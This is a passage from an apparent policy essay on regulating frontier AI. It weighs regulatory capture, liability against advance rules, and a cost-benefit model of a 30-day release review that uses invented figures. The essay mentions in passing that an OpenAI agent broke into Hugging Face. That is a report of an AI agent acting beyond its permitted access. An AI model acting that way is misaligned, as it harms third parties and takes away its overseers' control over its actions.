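None of these studies compares a public regulator with a private body policing the same companies, so they cannot show which is easier to capture. But the members of an industry body usually sit on its board and fund its work from the start, whereas an industry has to work to gain that kind of influence over a public agency.

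The public also has more ways to discover and correct a captured agency, through courts, legislators and the press. Smakman and Davies found that mature British regimes rely on several independent institutions that hold one another to account. They also warn that telling a regulator to promote innovation or competitiveness can compromise safety without much public benefit. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two roles in 1974.

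Secrecy removes much of this advantage. In a 1991 model by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, an agency can favour an industry by hiding from legislators something it has learned about the companies. A frontier AI regulator would handle classified tests and trade secrets, so it could justify hiding information more easily than most agencies. Publishing its criteria and the reasons for each decision would help, even if it had to withhold the details of an attack.

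Ball raises a different danger, that a central regulator would give doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose incomes AI threatens, one place to lobby for restrictions on a competitor. A regulator with a wide remit, like the one in Jayapal's charter framework, would be exposed to this lobbying. A teachers' union would gain much less from lobbying a regulator that could refuse a model only if it was likely to cause mass casualties or severe damage. A president could still pressure such a regulator to punish a disfavoured company, which is a good reason to let courts review its orders quickly.

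### When rules before the event beat liability after it

Rules set in advance are worthwhile only if the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to prevent harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether it is.

Developers know more than government about most faults in their own models, which favours liability for those faults. But government may know more about which capabilities a terrorist group lacks, and an inspector who visits several developers can notice a danger common to all of them.

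**Ability to pay.** In an invented example, a disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage, and the developer responsible has $100 billion. A precaution costing $300 million would reduce the chance of disaster from 0.4% to 0.3%. The public would gain 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so the precaution is worth buying.

If the developer must pay for any disaster it causes, whether or not it was careful, the $300 million precaution saves it only $100 million on average (0.1% of $100 billion), so the developer won't buy it. A negligence rule works better here because a developer that takes the required care owes nothing. The precaution then saves the developer its entire expected liability of $400 million (0.4% of $100 billion), which is more than the precaution costs. With only $50 billion to lose, however, the developer would save just $200 million under the negligence rule, so it would skip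 the precaution under either rule.

The negligence rule also requires a court to know which precaution the developer should have taken, and frontier AI has few accepted precautions. Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but it would make developers more careful only if insurers could observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly.

An AI company can escape a lawsuit if nobody can show that its model was involved. OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at Hugging Face, so the victim knew whom to blame, but an attacker who gets help from a chatbot may leave no evidence of which company's model they used. Courts normally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm. If investigators know that the attacker used one of four companies' models but cannot tell which, each company has a 25% chance of being responsible, and under the normal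 rule none of them pays.

**Administrative costs.** A regulator checks whether a company is complying even if nothing goes wrong, while a court examines its conduct only after harm. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that this makes negligence rules cheaper to enforce. The saving is large for an activity with thousands of participants and few accidents, but small for frontier AI, because inspecting a handful of developers costs little compared with a catastrophe.

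Regulation suits catastrophic harm better than liability does, because inability to pay and the difficulty of tracing the culprit outweigh developers' better knowledge of the risks. Still, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack information and liability deters companies less when they might escape paying. A law that protects certified developers from lawsuits gives up part of the benefit of combining them.

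### Eight conditions, and where frontier AI stands

Shavell's conditions help decide when rules should apply before harm occurs. Whether an agency, a profession or an industry body should write those rules depends on the industry and the harm.

| Condition | Which rule-maker it favours, and why | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and reversibility of harm | Large, permanent harm favours a statutory regulator that can act before release. A guideline suits harm that people can notice and repair. | The worst harm could be catastrophic. A company can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall one that people have downloaded. |
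| Who bears the harm | Harm to strangers favours a statutory regulator, since members of a private body can ignore them. An industry body works better when an accident hurts all its members. | Developers share a reputation, but bystanders could bear most of the damage. |
| Agreement on tests | Settled tests favour approval, or audits by any competent body. Without them, broad duties leave room for experts to try different methods. | Tests can reveal some dangers but cannot establish that a model is safe. |
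| Number of firms | A few firms favour direct regulation, because an agency can watch each one. Thousands of firms favour an SRO that spreads the cost of inspection. | Between about five and a dozen developers, depending on the definition. |
| Competitive pressure | Strong pressure favours a binding rule for every rival. Weak pressure leaves more room for voluntary cooperation. | Intense, though companies have accepted short pauses after visible failures. |
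| Moral disagreement | Deep disagreement favours a legislature and a regulator with lay members. Shared aims favour a professional body. | Nearly everyone wants to prevent mass deaths. People disagree about how much risk the benefits justify. |
| State capacity | A skilled, well-funded government favours a statutory regulator. A weak one may need an SRO or licensed evaluators. | Government can test models, but it has few specialists and limited access. |
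| Ease of moving abroad | If firms can leave easily, international rules or conditions on local sales work better than rules about where a firm is based. | Developers cannot easily give up American customers and computing, but foreign open-weight models are available to anyone. |

The rows bear on different jobs, so adding them up would be a mistake. The threat to strangers and the pressure of competition are reasons to give public officials the power to compel and punish. Unsettled tests and a shortage of specialists are reasons to use private experts to design and run the checks, which a frontier AI law can do while still giving officials those powers.

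The case for professional bodies is currently the weakest of the three. Fertility doctors adopted single-embryo transfers once better technique had reduced the drawbacks for patients and clinics. AI developers have fewer agreed practices, and an engineer's caution may put their employer months behind a rival. Professional guidelines could achieve much more if reliable, inexpensive tests became available.

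The capacity a rule-maker needs also depends on the task. A government can stop a hosted model with a letter, but it needs much more skill to judge whether it should. Ball doubts that Congress would fund an AI regulator properly. His example is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which he describes as underfunded and reliant on outdated computers. Yet the same bureau administers the controls that took Fable 5 offline.

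Some of these conditions could change quickly. If cheaper training let fifty companies build equally dangerous models, a small agency would struggle to watch them all. An SRO would look more attractive, and its budget would depend less on any one member. If the number of companies stayed near five and the government's testing centre kept growing, there would be less reason to create an SRO.

### What would justify a 30-day review?

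Even where a statutory regulator seems the best choice, a particular check may cost more than it saves. Take a compulsory review that delays each release by 30 days. All the numbers here are invented:

- Each day of delay costs $20 million, so the total cost *C* is 30 × $20 million = $600 million.
- A dangerous release would cause harm *H* of $50 billion.
- The review catches a share *d* of dangerous releases, here half.
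- The chance that a given release is dangerous is *p*.

On average, the review prevents *p* × *d* × *H* of harm. It pays for itself if this is more than *C*:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*d* × *H*) = $0.6 billion ÷ (0.5 × $50 billion) = 2.4%

Now suppose that a professional or industry body already publishes the same test as a guideline. Companies can run it without delaying a release, and a share *c* of them, here 70%, do so and obey the result. The compulsory review then adds protection only for the other 30% of releases:

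*p* > *C* ÷ ((1 − *c*) × *d* × *H*) = $0.6 billion ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 × $50 billion) = 8%

The guideline more than triples the chance of harm needed to justify the review. Different assumptions about compliance and detection give these thresholds:

| Share of dangerous releases caught | No guideline | 50% comply | 70% comply | 90% comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.8% | 9.6% | 16% | 48% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 8% | 24% |
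| 90% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 13.3% |

Better detection lowers the threshold, and better voluntary compliance raises it. A threshold of 8% is very high for a single release. If releases were that dangerous, each one would still carry a 5.2% chance of disaster under the guideline, and ten independent releases would carry a chance of about 41% of at least one disaster. If the true danger is far lower, these numbers don't justify a 30-day review of every release.

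The case for it is stronger under other assumptions. If the possible harm is $500 billion, the threshold falls from 8% to 0.8%. Cutting the delay to five days, perhaps by starting the review before the developer finishes the product, would alone lower the threshold from 8% to 1.3%. The regulator could also review only models with new abilities, where *p* is probably higher.

The second formula assumes that companies ignoring the guideline are no more dangerous than the rest, which probably understates the danger they pose. High average compliance is less reassuring if the careless companies are the ones that ignore the guideline. If those companies make 30% of releases but account for 60% of the danger, the threshold falls from 8% to 4%.

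The model also leaves out several costs and benefits:

- **False alarms.** If there is no guideline, and the review wrongly blocks 5% of safe releases at a cost of $2 billion each, the threshold rises from 2.4% to about 2.8%.
- **Deterrence.** Companies may test more carefully because they expect a review, so the review can prevent harm without catching anything itself.
- **Harm before release.** A check at release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in.
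- **Irreversible harm.** An average treats a small chance of an enormous loss like a larger chance of a moderate one. Many people would pay extra to avoid deaths or damage that nobody can undo.
- **Who pays for delay.** Some of the $20 million a day is profit that moves to a rival, which is a loss to the company but not to society. Users may also lose benefits that never appear in the company's accounts.

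Competition greatly affects how much a company loses by waiting. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into an index of models' capabilities. Between February 2024 and June 2026, models that led this index did so for a median of seven weeks. A company that waited 30 days while its rivals did not would lose about three-fifths of a lead that long (30 of 49 days).

If every developer has to wait 30 days before releasing a model, their order and the length of each one's lead stay the same. Users get every new model a month later, but no company loses its place by being careful. A compulsory review can therefore put each developer at less of a disadvantage than a voluntary one that only careful developers undergo. This benefit shrinks if a foreign competitor can reach the same customers without waiting.
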